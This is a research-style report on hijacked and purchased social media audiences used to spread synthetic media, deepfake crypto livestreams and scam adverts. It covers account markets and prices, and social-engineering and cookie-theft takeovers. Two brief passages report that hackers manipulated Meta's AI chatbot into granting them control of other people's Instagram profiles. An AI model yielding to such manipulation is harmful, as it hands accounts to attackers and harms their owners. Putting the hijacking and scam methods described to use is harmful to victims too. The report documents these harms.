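# Hijacked and purchased online communities as distribution channels for synthetic media

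## Pages, groups and channels as audiences that can change hands

A Facebook Page or YouTube channel can change hands without its followers doing anything. Someone who wants to spread synthetic media (images, video, audio or text produced wholly or largely by generative AI) can therefore take over an audience instead of building one. The takeover itself does not require AI. In 2022 the Paraguayan account @InfoVacunatePy, a government-linked source of news about vaccination sites, became @HonorColoradoOk. Honor Colorado is a movement within the Colorado Party (Laconich, Parra and Saldivar, 2019, in *Twitter and Elections*), which was in government in 2022. More than 22,000 people who had followed an account about vaccines found political posts in their timelines overnight.

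*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025), a study of YouTube channels that change identity, recounts this case from a report in the newspaper ABC Color. The timing was sensitive because a presidential election was about a year off and, according to LatinNews' *Ruling Colorados dealt twin corruption blow* (2022), the two factions of the ruling party faced primaries that December. Followers complained, the press took up the story, and the owners removed the account within days. It is less clear whether money changed hands, since *Chameleon Channels* describes the sale only as alleged. The case is also unusual because people noticed the change, which was hard to miss when a vaccine service became a party faction in an election season. *Chameleon Channels* reports that many such changes go unnoticed.

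### Who controls a Page, a group or a channel

A Facebook Page is a public profile for a business, cause, public figure or hobby. Its administrators post, and its followers may see those posts in their feeds. A YouTube channel works the same way for video, and its followers are called subscribers. In a Facebook group, the members post to one another. The digital-rights organisation EFF describes groups as best suited to conversation between members and Pages as a way to reach a larger public.

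An administrator is an account that can post as a Page or channel, or run a group, and appoint other administrators. A takeover depends on the power to appoint. According to *About Page access*, a copy of Meta's help text on ChatArchitect's site, a person with full control of a Page can give or remove anyone's access, including that of others with full control. So a newcomer who gets full control can lock out the founder. Facebook deactivates a Page if no one has full control of it, but the person in control can be a stranger to the followers.

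According to Meta's *Pages and Groups*, group administrators can also require approval for each new member, ask applicants up to three questions, and appoint moderators with narrower powers. Approval is optional, and where administrators leave it off, a stranger can join and start posting without any control over the group.

Some YouTube channels run through a Brand Account, a type of Google account that lets several people manage a channel without sharing a password. Each Brand Account has one primary owner, and under the rules in YouTube's *Change channel owners & managers with a Brand Account*, anyone who has been an owner for seven days can take over that role. YouTube now encourages people to use a newer system, channel permissions, but owners cannot transfer ownership through it, according to YouTube's *Migrate from Brand Account user access to channel permissions*. Sellers therefore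 have to use a Brand Account. Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses, gives sellers a process that does not involve the subscribers: convert the channel to a Brand Account, add the buyer as an owner, wait seven days, promote the buyer to primary owner, then remove the seller.

### Why followers stay when the name changes

A YouTube channel has a display title, a unique handle beginning with @, and a 24-character ID beginning with "UC" that appears in the channel's basic web address. The owner can change the title and the handle twice each in any 14 days. The owner can also rewrite the description and replace the picture, but the ID never changes.

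In effect, people subscribe to the ID. The owner can change the name and picture they remember, and every subscription carries over. A web address based on a handle may not stay with the channel. Under the rules in YouTube's *Change, view, or hide your handle*, an old handle keeps working for 14 days and then becomes free for other users to claim. Someone who typed in the old address a month later might find an unrelated channel there, while the channel they subscribed to carried on under its new name. Cuevas and colleagues cite research on Twitter users who registered handles that others had given up, to collect the links and reputation that still pointed to them. Those users did not get the followers, whereas a person who takes over the account itself does and can then change its name.

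The fixed ID also made it possible for Cuevas and colleagues to do their study. They collected YouTube channels listed for sale on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, and recorded the state of each one every three days on average. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers posted videos of entertaining facts, made mostly with AI tools. It later became a political news channel, with no visible trace of its earlier identity. Researchers could use the ID to link the two identities, but a subscriber who opened the app saw an unfamiliar news channel and would have had to remember subscribing to something else.

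Facebook works in much the same way, since administrators can edit the details attached to a Page ID (Meta, *Manage a Page*). Platforms differ more in what they tell followers. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2023) reported that Facebook kept a log of a Page's old names and notified followers of popular Pages when a name changed, while Reddit did not allow users to change their names. Twitter and YouTube had no comparable safeguard. YouTube does remove a channel's verification badge when the owner changes its name, but this can alert only the audiences of verified channels, and a missing badge is easy to overlook.

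### What counts as repurposing

Repurposing means changing an account's identity and content while keeping its followers. It can happen without a change of control, as when someone who has owned a recipe Page for ten years turns it into a political one. A Page can also be sold without being repurposed, if the buyer keeps posting the same recipes.

Elmas and colleagues study misleading repurposing, in which an account takes on a new identity or purpose in a way that hides its past from the public. This definition excludes @POTUS, which passes from one US president to the next, because everyone understands that it does. Elmas and colleagues leave out the case in which hackers from the Anonymous collective renamed Burger King's Twitter account after McDonald's. The hackers also wrote in the profile that the company had just been sold to its rival, so the prank was obvious and people could still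 tell whose account it had been.

Cuevas and colleagues use a test that depends less on judging intent. They compare two snapshots of a channel and call it repurposed if a reader could see no connection between the old handle and title and the new ones. The new description must also not mention the old identity, share text with the old description or link to the same websites or accounts. A change from @HealthReporter to @TheHealthReporter does not count. A change from @HealthReporter to @247News would prompt a check for any overlap in subject or links.

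Neither test measures harm. Among the channels that Cuevas and colleagues followed, a sports page became a musician's page, and an entertainment page became an influencer's travel diary. Followers of such a channel may feel misled about how the musician got an audience, but nobody has defrauded them. The researchers worry about the share of channels that move to policy-sensitive content, meaning subjects that platform rules regulate closely, such as politics, health, gambling and cryptocurrency. A post on these subjects does not necessarily break a rule.

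Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) is Meta's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people about who is behind them. It often occurs alongside repurposing, but either can occur without the other. One person who quietly turns a pet Page into a political Page has repurposed it without a network. Elmas and colleagues point out that this may still fall under Facebook's wider rule on inauthentic behaviour, which covers misleading people about the identity or purpose of whatever an account represents. A CIB network can consist entirely of new accounts that never had another identity.

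### Four routes to an existing audience

In this report, "audience capture" means gaining control of somebody else's following. An operator can do this by hijacking an account, buying one, growing one on harmless content and then changing what it posts, or entering a group that other people built. Writers on social media use the phrase for something close to the opposite, when followers gradually shape what a creator makes because the creator learns what they reward.

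Hijacking means taking control without the owner's consent. Elmas and colleagues mention the YouTube channel of the Chilean musician Aisack, which hackers renamed and redecorated to look like an official Tesla channel and used to run bitcoin schemes. A more recent method exploits the platform's own software. Hutchinson (2026), in *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents*, reported that hackers had tricked Meta's AI chatbot into giving them control of Instagram profiles, and that this still seemed possible after Meta had worked on a fix. A hijacker immediately gains the account's followers, its real age, and a reputation that somebody else earned. The rightful owner is likely to notice and complain, so the hijacker has reason to use the account fast.

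A buyer gets the account from a willing seller and can choose it by size and subject, at prices that vary considerably by subject. It is less certain that the account will be old or well established. On the channels that Cuevas and colleagues found on Fameswap and later saw repurposed, the oldest video still visible was about 20 months old on average, against roughly 11 years in a random comparison group. Some of that gap may come from owners deleting old videos before or after a sale. Cuevas and colleagues think buyers look for channels that seem established, with a decent spread of uploads, and that these are often not old. They also warn that some sellers probably inflate their subscriber counts with fake engagement, in which case part of the audience does not exist.

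The third route is to build an audience rather than steal or buy one. An operator starts an account, posts things that people like, and changes the subject once the following is large enough. Elmas and colleagues describe a Russian troll account that was first called Pen_Air. As Blacks4DTrump it grew from about 1,200 followers to 9,000, and after 11 months it deleted all its tweets and reappeared as southlonestar2, supposedly a far-right American. This route gives the operator a real account history and full control from the first day, but it takes time and can attract followers who have no interest in what the account posts. Many of the accounts that Elmas and colleagues studied had joined follow-back schemes, in which users promise to follow anyone who follows them.

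Often one party builds an account's following and another changes its identity. During the 2015 elections in Turkey, an anonymous account called Oy ve Hilesi ("Vote and Fraud") attacked Oy ve Ötesi ("Vote and Beyond"), an organisation sympathetic to the opposition. The account had begun as a fake profile of an attractive young woman who tweeted romantic quotations. Once it had 40,000 followers, its creator sold it on an underground forum, and the buyer deleted the old tweets and changed the name, description and picture. Elmas and colleagues found that it still had 34,000 followers in September 2022.

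Joining a group gives an operator the least ownership of an audience. An operator who joins a neighbourhood or hobby group gains no followers and keeps nothing if the administrators remove them. But their posts appear where people already talk to each other, and benefit from some of the trust that members have in the group. An operator who becomes an administrator has far more control, because only administrators can change a group's settings or appoint other administrators.

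### Followers, strangers and pay

A large following does not guarantee that many people will see a post. When someone follows an account, its posts become eligible for that person's feed, and the platform's ranking system decides which ones to show. Platforms also recommend posts to people who do not follow the account. Taking over an account directly makes the operator's posts eligible for its followers' feeds, but recommendations depend on how the platform rates the account and its posts, and on how people react to them. Operators therefore use engagement bait, which means posts designed to draw likes, comments and shares.

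Cuevas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that YouTube may be more likely to recommend an established channel than a new one. Consistent with this, they found that channels on Fameswap tended to gain a few subscribers each week even before any change of identity. They attribute this growth to YouTube still recommending the channels' older videos.

Their figures also suggest that a subscriber count is a poor guide to how many people will watch the next video. The repurposed Fameswap channels averaged about 189,000 subscribers and 114,000 views per video, while the comparison channels averaged about 103,000 subscribers and 211,000 views. These averages don't show that repurposed channels do worse, because a handful of very popular channels can swing them and the difference in views was not statistically significant. The subscriber count is still valuable to an operator, partly because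 people take it as a sign that a channel is genuine, even when few of the subscribers are watching.

An existing account can also offer access to platform payments. Facebook admits creators to its payment programme by invitation, according to *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026), a report on prominent neo-Nazi accounts that Meta had been paying through the programme. Someone who took over a Page that had already been invited would avoid the wait, provided that the invitation survived the change of hands. Outsiders have trouble checking whether an account is being paid. Cuevas and colleagues knew of no reliable way to tell whether a YouTube channel was earning money from the platform, so they could not say whether YouTube had cut off payments to the repurposed channels it had left online.

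## How accounts with large followings are hijacked

In most public reports of hijackings, the account's owner lets the hijacker in, usually thinking they are agreeing to paid work, and nobody breaks into the platform's systems. Many YouTube creators publish an email address for business offers. *Phishing campaign targets YouTube creators with cookie theft malware* (Shen, 2021) describes hackers who wrote to those addresses, posing as companies that wanted a paid video about a product such as antivirus software, a photo editor or a game. Shen's team at Google had been working against these hackers since late 2019. Creators who agreed to make a video received a link to download the product, which was malware.

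The software copied the session cookies from the creator's browser. These small files keep someone logged in to a website between visits, so anyone who has a copy can use the account without the password or the one-time code that two-step verification requires. Shen suggests that hackers returned to this old technique because more people were using such codes. In this campaign the software also left few traces on the creator's computer, so security products were less likely to warn the creator afterwards.

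Google linked about 15,000 email accounts and at least 1,011 web domains to the hackers, who had answered job adverts on a Russian-speaking forum. Google blocked 1.6 million of their messages and reported that the volume of such messages on Gmail had fallen by 99.6% since May 2021. The hackers responded by using other email providers and moving conversations to WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord.

Other hijackers pose as the platform and typically warn the owner that an account has broken a rule and may be closed. The message links to a fake login page. The news site Index.vn reported that hijackers using fake messages from Meta support had taken about 30,000 Facebook business accounts, which they quickly exploited or sold. The hackers who tricked Meta's AI chatbot into giving them Instagram profiles did not have to contact the owners.

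### How the owner loses control

A hijacker can take over a Facebook Page without the owner's login by getting the owner to make them an administrator. CheckFirst's *Facebook Hustles* (2023), an investigation of scam adverts, describes the case of Helen Austin, a Canadian singer who received an email offering her a paid appearance on a podcast with Tony Terry, an American R&B singer. The organisers claimed that Nike was the sponsor, and usually offered about $2,000. On a video call, a man asked Austin to share her screen and told her to change some settings on her Page before the recording. One of the changes made a profile called "Online Events" an administrator.

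A couple of hours later Austin had doubts and tried to undo the change, but she was no longer an administrator. She could still see new administrators join, and scam adverts soon appeared on the Page. Gordon Garris, a musician in the United States, lost his Page in a similar way. Both asked Meta for help, but neither had recovered their Page when CheckFirst published its findings.

The hijackers had apparently taken Terry's own Page first, in September 2022. It went from a few posts a year to several a day, which alternated between photographs of Terry and videos that seemed likely to go viral, such as one of a dog pushing a trolley. CheckFirst thinks the videos were meant to attract followers, so that the next target would receive an offer from someone who looked popular.

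Some hijackers then change the account's name. Shen found that many of the stolen YouTube channels had a new name, picture and videos that imitated a technology company or cryptocurrency exchange. TechRadar's *Verified Facebook accounts are being hacked to spread malware* describes hijackers who renamed popular Facebook Pages, one with more than seven million followers, to resemble Meta or Google, then bought adverts that spread malicious software.

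### Stolen Pages as advertisers

Between 15 and 26 May 2023, CheckFirst found more than 1,500 scam adverts on about 90 Pages that hijackers had taken from artists and other creators. The adverts showed politicians and celebrities in invented scandals or praising invented investments. They linked to 162 web domains hosting imitations of 60 news outlets, including Le Monde and the BBC. Visitors who left a phone number received a sales call. When a CheckFirst investigator posed as a customer, the caller pressed for a first payment of €999 and promised a return of 37% to 41%. CheckFirst describes the pictures as stock photographs and photomontages rather than AI-generated images, but the method would work the same way with either.

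Sessa (2023), a researcher at EU DisinfoLab, wrote that the scammers had gained control of hundreds of creators' Pages that together reached over 10 million users. According to CheckFirst, the 10 million is an estimate for all of the more than 500 Pages the scammers controlled, not only those taken from creators. About 440 of the Pages reposted viral videos, and administrators in Bangladesh ran nearly all of these. Some, like Terry's, had been taken from their owners, but it is unclear how many. The Pages that carried the adverts had a median of 2,500 followers, although one had more than two million.

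Most of these Pages had so few followers that hijacking them gave the scammers little audience. Facebook shows an advert to the people the advertiser pays to reach, so a singer's Page in Canada could carry adverts to strangers in Belgium. The scammers probably gained the identity of a real person with a real history on the site. They also built imitation online shops, which CheckFirst believes helped them look like ordinary businesses when they bought adverts. They seem to have paid for the adverts themselves, since five of the Page owners told CheckFirst that they had lost no money. The few campaigns with published spending figures cost under $100 each. CheckFirst's total of up to $150,000 in less than 15 days assumes that every advert cost $100, so it is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

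In the United States, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found a network of Pages, at least one of them stolen, that had spent over $13 million on more than 110,000 adverts since 2020. The adverts offered fake government benefits and "free" Trump merchandise.

### The Pictures of the Year Page

Pictures of the Year International, an annual photography competition run from the University of Missouri, posted contest news on its Facebook Page until the Page was hijacked in March 2024. According to PetaPixel's *Picture of the Year Competition Hacked Amid Avalanche of Bizarre AI Images* (2024), strange AI-generated images began to appear there on 13 March, and the hijackers renamed the Page "Native American Culture". Someone complained in a note on one of the posts that the hijackers had "kicked off all our admins". Kay-Chin Tay, co-director of the competition's Asian arm, confirmed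 the hack, and the team could do little except report it to Facebook.

Nobody established the hijackers' motive. Two researchers then studying AI images on Facebook, whose work a later section covers, had seen spammers use such images to sell products, send people to outside websites or build bigger audiences. People who follow a photography competition are more likely than most to notice, and dislike, a fake photograph. If the hijackers picked the Page deliberately, they probably cared more about how many followers it had than who those followers were. They may instead have taken whichever Page they could get.

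The same kind of takeover can threaten a creator's income. Engadget's *How a social engineering hack turned these Facebook pages* describes how hijackers gained access to the Meta business account of Hannah Shaw, known as the "Kitten Lady", who teaches people to care for newborn kittens and has over a million followers. She nearly lost the Page she had spent more than a decade building.

### Deepfake livestreams on stolen channels

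On YouTube, hijackers often use a stolen channel for a giveaway scam. They run a livestream that shows a famous person and promises to double any cryptocurrency viewers send to a given address. Viewers who send cryptocurrency get nothing back and cannot reverse the payment. *Cryptocurrency Giveaway Scam with YouTube Live Stream* (Vakilinia, 2022) describes a version in which the scammers played a genuine recording of a famous person and added the announcement around it. With a deepfake, which is video or audio that AI has created or altered to show someone doing or saying something they did not, scammers can make the famous person appear to make the offer directly.

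The security company Bitdefender called these takeovers "stream-jacking". The Record reported that Bitdefender's researchers found channels where hijackers had deleted the old videos or made them private, and had rewritten the descriptions to resemble Tesla's. At that time, many streams still rebroadcast genuine footage. By 2024, when Bitdefender published *Stream-Jacking 2.0*, hijackers were using deepfakes and timing their streams to cryptocurrency news.

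DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024) describes one stream from 18 June that year. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, learned of the stream when YouTube recommended it to one of the group's researchers at about 6 pm. More than three hours earlier, a member of the channel's online community had warned the owner about an apparent hack, but the owner seemed to dismiss the warning. The stream ran for over seven hours, looping the deepfake and restarting every two hours with a countdown clock.

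Some hijackers let only long-time subscribers use the chat, which keeps other viewers from posting warnings, according to Creator Handbook. Its list of victims includes Costa Rica's presidency and the Australian broadcaster 7News. OECD's *AI-Generated Avatar Used in YouTube Cryptocurrency Scam* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that hijackers used the Indian podcaster Ranveer Allahbadia's channel for a deepfake Musk scam in September 2024 and that YouTube later restored it. A newer variation uses AI-generated presenters instead of celebrities. Kantra's *How AI Crypto Influencers on YouTube Are Stealing Real Money* (2025) describes such presenters on hijacked accounts talking viewers through steps that emptied the viewers' own wallets.

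### How much the livestreams earn

The best measurement comes from *Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the University of California San Diego, Google and the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. For 26 weeks from July 2023, their software searched YouTube every half hour for livestreams about cryptocurrency. It recorded short samples, followed any links or QR codes to outside websites, and collected the payment addresses on those sites. The researchers then looked up the addresses in public records of cryptocurrency transactions. They attributed a payment to a stream if it arrived during the stream or within eight hours of its end.

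The study found 2,069 scam streams on 1,632 channels. About four in every 100,000 views produced a victim, and 399 senders paid about $1.9 million in total. Payments at any time to the same addresses came to $4.7 million, which would be a better figure if many victims paid late, but it probably includes money unrelated to the streams. The $1.9 million works out to a little over $900 per stream, but earnings were very uneven. Half of the total came from 20 payments averaging about $48,000, and a third of the scam websites received nothing.

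The study does not show how much of this came from stolen channels. The channels had a median of 16,800 subscribers, and the researchers thought the largest, with 19 million, was probably stolen. Cuevas and colleagues read the same study as evidence that scammers don't need to hijack channels. They point to a channel called "Ripple XRP", which had 114,000 subscribers and looked legitimate. Search also brought in viewers, since 93% of the streams used a cryptocurrency term in the title, description or channel name.

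Scammers can make millions of dollars from a single news event. Tenable's *Fake Bitcoin, Ethereum, Dogecoin, Cardano, Ripple and Shiba Inu Giveaways Proliferate* reported that they took over $9 million around Musk's appearance on Saturday Night Live in May 2021, partly through hijacked YouTube accounts. In October 2025, a deepfake of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, ran during the company's keynote and drew up to 100,000 viewers, five times the audience of the real stream, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake of Nvidia CEO Used in Crypto Scam Livestream* (2025).

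The largest recent case coincided with Tesla's presentation of a "flying" Roadster on 15 October 2026. *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a deepfake Musk drew 500,000 viewers. Within two hours, hundreds of customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase tried to pay the scammers, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-захист Coinbase заблокував переказ $4,7 млн шахраям із дипфейком Ілона Маска* (2026). Even 200 such customers would be 40 in every 100,000 viewers, ten times the rate that Liu and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because it sets attempted payments in one unusually successful scam against completed payments in thousands of ordinary ones.

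Arntz (2026) reports in *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto* that Coinbase's software blocked about $4.7 million, or 91% of the money. The remaining $460,000 or so was not blocked, and customers of other exchanges may also have paid. Liu and colleagues had identified exchanges as a promising place to intervene, since at least 58% of the payments in their Twitter and YouTube data came from exchanges. It is unclear whether the Tesla or Nvidia streams ran on stolen channels.

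### Why hijackers want influential accounts

Cuevas and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe a shift from compromising many small accounts to taking over a smaller number of influential ones. They suggest that influence has become easier to turn into money, particularly in finance and cryptocurrency. One hijacker used the account of the SEC, the US financial regulator, for posts that moved the market. Thousands of small accounts could not have had the same effect, because traders reacted to who appeared to be speaking. Another hijacker used the account of Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to spread links to a phishing site.

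Large channels help giveaway scams mostly by reaching more people. At four victims per 100,000 views, if every subscriber watched once, a channel with 16,800 subscribers would produce fewer than one victim and a channel with 19 million would produce several hundred. The real numbers are lower because few subscribers watch any particular stream, but a small channel has to rely heavily on search and recommendations to find viewers.

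Small accounts still have some value. Shen found stolen channels on sale for $3 to $4,000, depending on subscriber count, and the Pages in *Facebook Hustles* show that an advertiser can use an account with hardly any followers.

### Recovery, and the hurry to use a stolen account

A stolen audience loses its value to the hijacker once the owner gets the account back. Google reported in 2021 that YouTube had automatically recovered over 99% of hijacked channels, and that it had restored about 4,000 accounts in the campaign that Shen described. The percentage covers only hijackings that Google knew about, and it does not show how long recovery took. A hijacker who controls a channel for a few hours can still run a profitable stream, especially during a news event that viewers are already searching for. Channels in the data that Liu and colleagues collected averaged only 1.3 streams in six months,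 which is consistent with brief hijackings, although scammers may also have discarded channels of their own.

In October 2026 YouTube began to pause uploads, livestreams and several other functions on channels it suspects have been hijacked. It usually completes a review within 24 hours, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube halts uploads on suspected hacked channels, typically for 24 hours*. The pause applies to the real owner as well as the hijacker. Viewers can still watch the channel and its payments continue, according to Rao (2026), in *Your YouTube feed might soon be free*, although Rijo notes that recent videos may go private. YouTube's announcement does not mention name or picture changes, so a hijacker may still be able to rebrand a paused channel. The pause also protects owners from having their channel terminated for what a hijacker posts on it. In its 2025 guidance, YouTube warned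 that it might reject an appeal against termination if the owner had not fully recovered the account.

Facebook Page owners have had less reliable help. Sessa reported that when creators complained about their stolen Pages, Meta sometimes deleted the Pages instead of returning them. Deletion stops scammers from using a Page, but the owner loses the audience they had built. In 2024 CheckFirst found that the scam was still running and judged Meta's response inadequate.

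Hijackers have less reason to hurry when account recovery is slow. Creators were still reporting offers from the fake Tony Terry team at the end of May 2023, eight months after Terry's Page was taken over. CheckFirst also suspects that the scammers reused some Pages to repost viral videos after Facebook blocked their adverts or the adverts expired.

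## The market for accounts, Pages and groups

Hijackers sell some of the accounts they steal, but buyers can also use a much larger and more open market. Thousands of people advertise social media accounts on ordinary websites that have categories, seller reviews and dispute services much like eBay's. The trade is not in itself illegal, according to *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024), although the platforms treat it as a breach of their rules.

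### How a sale works on Fameswap

Fameswap, where Cuevas and colleagues found the channels they tracked, lists YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Twitter/X accounts, as well as websites. A seller posts a description, a price and a category such as humour or sports, and buyers can make bids. To prove control of the account, the seller can paste a random string issued by Fameswap into its public profile, for example the description of a YouTube channel. A hijacker can do this too, so the check does not prove that the seller is the rightful owner.

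If the buyer pays before getting the account, the seller can keep both the money and the account, and the buyer can't easily complain to a platform that forbids the sale. Marketplaces deal with this through escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the account. Under Flippa's instructions for sales that use a separate escrow company, the two sides agree terms, the buyer wires the money to the company, and the seller hands over the account. The buyer then has a set period to inspect it, and the company pays the seller, less fees, once the buyer accepts. Fameswap runs its own escrow service and lets the buyer inspect the account after depositing the money, according to The Website Flip, a blog for people who buy and sell websites.

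Fameswap charges 3% for escrow, with a minimum of $50 that applies to any sale below about $1,667. Cuevas and colleagues found an average sale price of $731, at which the minimum fee is almost 7%. People trading cheap accounts therefore have some reason to finish the deal elsewhere, although they lose the protection of escrow.

Sellers usually transfer a YouTube channel through its Brand Account, which keeps the videos, subscribers and monetisation intact, according to OutlierKit, a company that publishes advice for channel sellers. The buyer must wait seven days to become primary owner, so a careful buyer would leave the money in escrow for at least that long. Some sellers on other marketplaces advertise that the original email address comes with the account. Without it, a buyer could lose the account if the seller used that address to reset the password.

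Sales seem to take about a month. Cuevas and colleagues found that listed YouTube channels changed their handles a median of 28.5 days after the listing appeared, though some took more than 200 days. They treat this delay as a rough proxy for the time to a sale.

### Forums, chat groups and direct approaches

Many deals leave no public record. People also trade accounts on the forum OGUser, in Telegram channels, on Discord and through private agreements with sellers they meet on Fameswap. SWAPD, another forum, vets people before admitting them, according to The Website Flip. Members then offer accounts in discussion threads.

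Mantzarlis (2026), in *How much does a TikTok account cost?*, counted more than 2,000 TikTok accounts for sale in a single WhatsApp group over five months, priced from 95 cents to $235. Most were located in Brazil and the United States, and some had built their followings by posting about health, news, politics or religion. Sellers promised that the accounts were ready to earn money through TikTok's shop or its payments to creators. Mantzarlis could not verify how many of the accounts were sold.

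An investigation by the publication Indicator found that US TikTok accounts sold at a premium in Brazilian WhatsApp groups because TikTok's payments for views vary widely by country. The groups also sold the identity and tax documents that buyers need in order to collect the payments. The accounts traded typically rely heavily on AI and don't show a presenter's face.

Beluri and colleagues also found 65 posts offering accounts on six hidden markets on the Tor network, which conceals who runs a site and who visits it. Sellers gave a Telegram handle or a website and settled payment elsewhere. Only one post named the account for sale. Of 42 posts offering TikTok accounts, 12 had identical or nearly identical text, which the researchers think may indicate coordination. They collected the posts by hand and took at most 25 per platform from each market, so the true number could be higher. But the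 open websites had tens of thousands of listings.

A buyer can also approach owners who have never advertised anything for sale. The Website Flip wrote to the administrators of Facebook groups and bought one with 54,000 members for $2,500. It wanted customers for its products and visitors for its website, and thought owning the group would make the website worth more.

In 2018, BBC News' *Facebook bans the sale of community groups* reported similar offers to people who ran local groups in Britain. Jon Morter, who ran a group of about 30,000 members in Essex, compared notes with other administrators and found that the same people had contacted several of them. These buyers already owned at least five groups and charged businesses for space on the banner picture. Morter had turned down $4,000 from an American company in 2014 for one of his music fan pages. In west London, nearly all 25,000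 members of one group left in protest when they learned that its administrator had sold it.

### A following built on disinformation

An account's buyer and its followers may know little about each other. Miguel and Grégoire, of the research organisation EU DisinfoLab, traced several Spanish accounts to an operator known as Sergarlo. The accounts promoted a blog called La Verdadera Izquierda ("The True Left"), which spread disinformation, and posted links to Amazon products that earned the operator a commission. One of the accounts, @YoEstoyConVox ("I'm with Vox"), supported the right-wing party Vox, despite the blog's left-wing name. José Casado, a local Vox politician, bought it for €200 when it had 3,000 followers.

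A small renewable-energy company bought another Twitter account, @Patria_Espana, along with a Facebook Page called Orgullo Patrio ("Patriotic Pride"). Someone had deleted the account's old tweets before the handover, but Sergarlo's automatic posting was still running, so at first the account kept tweeting the same Amazon links. The Page's former name was visible in Facebook's record of old names. The company told the newspaper El Diario that it had learned only after the purchase that both had spread extremist content and disinformation.

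After selling the account, the operator opened a new @Patria_Espana, blamed the loss of the old one on Twitter censorship, and began to gather followers again. El Diario confirmed at least two of the sales and found sellers advertising on ordinary Spanish-language sites, including the classifieds site Milanuncios and the forum ForoBeta.

### Asking prices and actual sales

Beluri and colleagues found 58 websites that traded in accounts and studied the 11 where at least some listings showed the account's handle. Between February and June 2024 they collected listings for 38,253 accounts. Accsmarket had the most, with 13,665, followed by Fameswap with 8,833. Humour and memes was the most common category.

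The sellers asked for over $64 million in total, with a median of $157 per account. The paper's conclusion gives the median as $120, without accounting for the difference. Prices depended heavily on the platform:

| Platform | Accounts listed | Median asking price |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9,087 | $759 |
| TikTok | 8,973 | $755 |
| Instagram | 12,658 | $298 |
| X | 3,319 | $17 |
| Facebook | 4,216 | $14 |

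The $64 million total is a poor measure of the typical account's asking price, because 345 listings priced above $20,000 make up $38 million of it. The other 37,908 average about $690. The paper's figures also conflict. It gives TikTok the largest total of any platform, at $12.8 million, and Facebook the smallest, at about $146,000, but five platforms within that range could not add up to $64 million. The medians are therefore a safer guide than the total.

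Cuevas and colleagues scraped Fameswap every day from 26 October 2024 to 31 March 2025. They found 25,404 listings across all platforms, with asking prices totaling $366.7 million and more than 2.6 billion claimed followers. The 4,641 YouTube listings had asking prices totaling $160.4 million, and their channels had 823 million subscribers in total, according to YouTube's own data. An earlier team had found only 3,112 Fameswap listings between 2019 and 2021. Some of the eightfold increase may be due to old listings that sellers had never deleted, which the later scrape included.

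Cuevas and colleagues found records of 2,930 escrow transactions on Fameswap, of which only 1,590 disclosed a price. Those 1,590 totaled $1.16 million, about 0.3% of the sum that sellers were asking. Even if the remaining transactions had the same average price, the total would be only about $2.1 million.

Cuevas and colleagues report an average asking price of $5,400, while disclosed sales averaged $731. Dividing the total asking price by the number of listings gives about $14,400, so the $5,400 average probably leaves out the most extreme prices. Sixteen listings were priced above $1 million. The researchers suspect that disclosed sales lean towards smaller and cheaper channels, and that more expensive ones are sold privately. If so, the gap between asking and selling prices is smaller than it looks, and the market is larger than the disclosed sales indicate.

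A listing may disappear because the account sold or because the seller withdrew it. In the data that Beluri and colleagues collected, the number of active listings fell at times while the cumulative total kept rising, but this does not show how many accounts sold. Only 29% of the listings linked to the account, and without a link nobody outside the deal can check what is for sale. The researchers found 185 listings for supposedly verified YouTube channels, none with a link, and thought sellers probably claimed verification to attract buyers.

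### What a thousand followers cost

Traders often compare accounts by price per 1,000 followers. Cuevas and colleagues cite earlier research that put the cost of artificial followers (fake accounts or other followers that a seller supplies on demand) at $16.52 per 1,000. The other figures below are prices divided by audience size. The lowest is for a Facebook Page with a Latin American audience that a seller advertised on ForoBeta.

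| What the buyer gets | Price | Audience | Per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All YouTube channels listed on Fameswap | $160.4 million asked | 823 million | about $195 | Cuevas and colleagues |
| The @YoEstoyConVox Twitter account | €200 paid | 3,000 | about €67 | Miguel and Grégoire |
| One Facebook group | $2,500 paid | 54,000 | about $46 | The Website Flip |
| Artificial followers | not applicable | not applicable | $16.52 | Cuevas and colleagues |
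| One Facebook Page on ForoBeta | $580 starting price | 60,000 | about $10 | Miguel and Grégoire |

The $195 figure is based on asking prices, and a few very expensive listings pull it up. Data from Beluri and colleagues suggest a much lower figure for an ordinary channel. Their median asking price for a YouTube listing was $759 and the median advertised follower count was 25,700, or roughly $30 per 1,000 followers. This is approximate because many listings gave a price without a follower count. Cuevas and colleagues found that the price per 1,000 followers varied widely by category, and that the median was well above the cost of artificial followers only in some categories.

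The Facebook group's $46 was actually paid, but it comes from one deal, and The Website Flip goes too far in using it as a general price for group members. Members also differ from subscribers as a product because they post to each other and can leave together, as the west London group did. A channel comes with old videos, a place in YouTube's recommendations and perhaps an income. Only 164 of the listings that Beluri and colleagues collected stated a monthly income, and the median was $136.

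Artificial followers raise an account's follower count without adding to its real audience. Buyers can use YouTube's data to confirm how many subscribers a channel has, but not how many are real people. A buyer who pays extra for a real audience has to trust the seller or look for signs such as views and comments, which are also for sale.

The follower counts that sellers advertise may be wrong. TikTok sellers in the data from Beluri and colleagues advertised a median of 20,807 followers, but the median among the TikTok accounts that the researchers could look up was one. Fraud may not explain this gap, because the listings with follower counts were not necessarily the ones with links. Nearly half of the linked TikTok accounts had also become inactive, which may have lowered the median.

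### Accounts in bulk

Some sellers offer accounts by the thousand. Beluri and colleagues found an X profile offering 1,000 accounts with 100,000 followers each and directing buyers to Telegram. Other sellers offer accounts that have no audience.

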